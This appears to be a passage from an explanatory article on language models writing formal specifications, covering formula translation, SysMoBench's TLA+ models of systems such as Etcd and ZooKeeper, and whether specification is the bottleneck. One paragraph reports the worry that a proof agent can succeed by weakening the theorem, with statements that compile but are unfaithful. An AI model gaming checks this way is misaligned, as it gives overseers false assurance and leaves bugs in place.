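| Starting point for the module | Satisfied the correct formula | Satisfied the translated formula |
|---|---|---|
| Translated formula | 30.0 | 33.7 |
| English description | 31.7 | 30.7 |

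Gemini solved about 38 circuits when it started from the correct formula, seven or eight more than without it. Writing a formula first did not improve the modules, and the researchers suspect that the formal language itself made the task harder.

An engineer who has only the English description could not compute the middle column. Of the 33.7 modules that satisfied the translated formula, only 25.7 were also confirmed to satisfy the correct one. The other eight, almost a quarter, would have a completed proof, but each either violates the intended formula or was too hard to check against it. Even so, the translated formula gives the engineer something to inspect and correct, which the direct route from English does not.

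### Describing a system that already exists

Sometimes the specification has to describe existing software. Engineers often write such specifications in TLA+, a language for modelling systems in which many things happen at once. They describe the possible states and steps, and a tool called TLC searches for a sequence of steps that breaks a rule. The result is useful only if the model behaves like the software.

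*SysMoBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write such models for eleven real systems. These range from a spinlock, a small mechanism that lets only one process use a resource at a time, to Etcd and ZooKeeper, which keep data consistent across several servers. According to the team's article for SIGOPS, the association for operating-systems researchers, the evaluation first checks whether the generated model compiles and whether TLC can run it. It then compares the generated model with recorded runs of the real system and finally tests whether the required rules hold.

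Leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on conformance to the real system. Tolmach and Klaus describe two of the failures. Asked to model Etcd's version of Raft, a published protocol that keeps servers in agreement, Claude essentially reproduced the specification printed in the Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. A model of ZooKeeper stored votes in a set, so old votes remained, while the real code overwrites a server's old vote with its new one.

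The recorded runs can expose such mismatches but, like any examples, can't rule them out. The 46% figure is an average for models used without special tools. According to a daily.dev summary of the SIGOPS article, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do significantly better.

### Whether writing specifications is the bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus, who see specification as the new bottleneck, give the example of a queue that several threads use at once. Before any proof can start, someone has to decide whether it should rule out memory errors or guarantee that items leave in the order they arrived, whether memory allocation can fail, and which operations other threads can interrupt. A perfect proof doesn't help if these choices are wrong. The verified kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, and by their account it took years of expert work on its specification before the proofs meant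 anything.

They also worry that an agent rewarded for completing proofs can succeed by weakening the theorem, which leaves the bug in place if nobody reads the new version. They cite a study in which an agent got 89.5% of its graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

The opposing view is that models can write specifications too. Faria and colleagues' results support it, as does Gemini's 77.8% on Codeforces problems. For at least 86% of the problems in that study, at least one of the six models found a specification that passed every example. These experiments used models from late 2025 and early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. Models can also help with the checking, as Claude did when it completed the 336 certificates that DafnyCert could not find.

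These results mostly concern translation. A Codeforces problem states the valid inputs and the required output in full, and the programs in Faria and colleagues' study came with code, comments and tests. Researchers need to know the right answer to score a specification, so their benchmarks include only tasks whose intended behaviour is already settled. For such tasks, translation will probably soon stop being the main obstacle. The evidence is thinner for large systems, where SysMoBench found the models weakest.

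The queue poses a different problem, because its designer may not yet have decided what should happen when memory runs out, so there is no intention for the specification to match. A model can ask the designer or guess, and the existing code is an obvious basis for a guess. In all four cases where the models in Faria and colleagues' study departed from the experts, the specification matched what the program did rather than its description. The programs were correct, so this did little harm, but a specification written this way for a program with a bug could include the bug, and the proof would then succeed.
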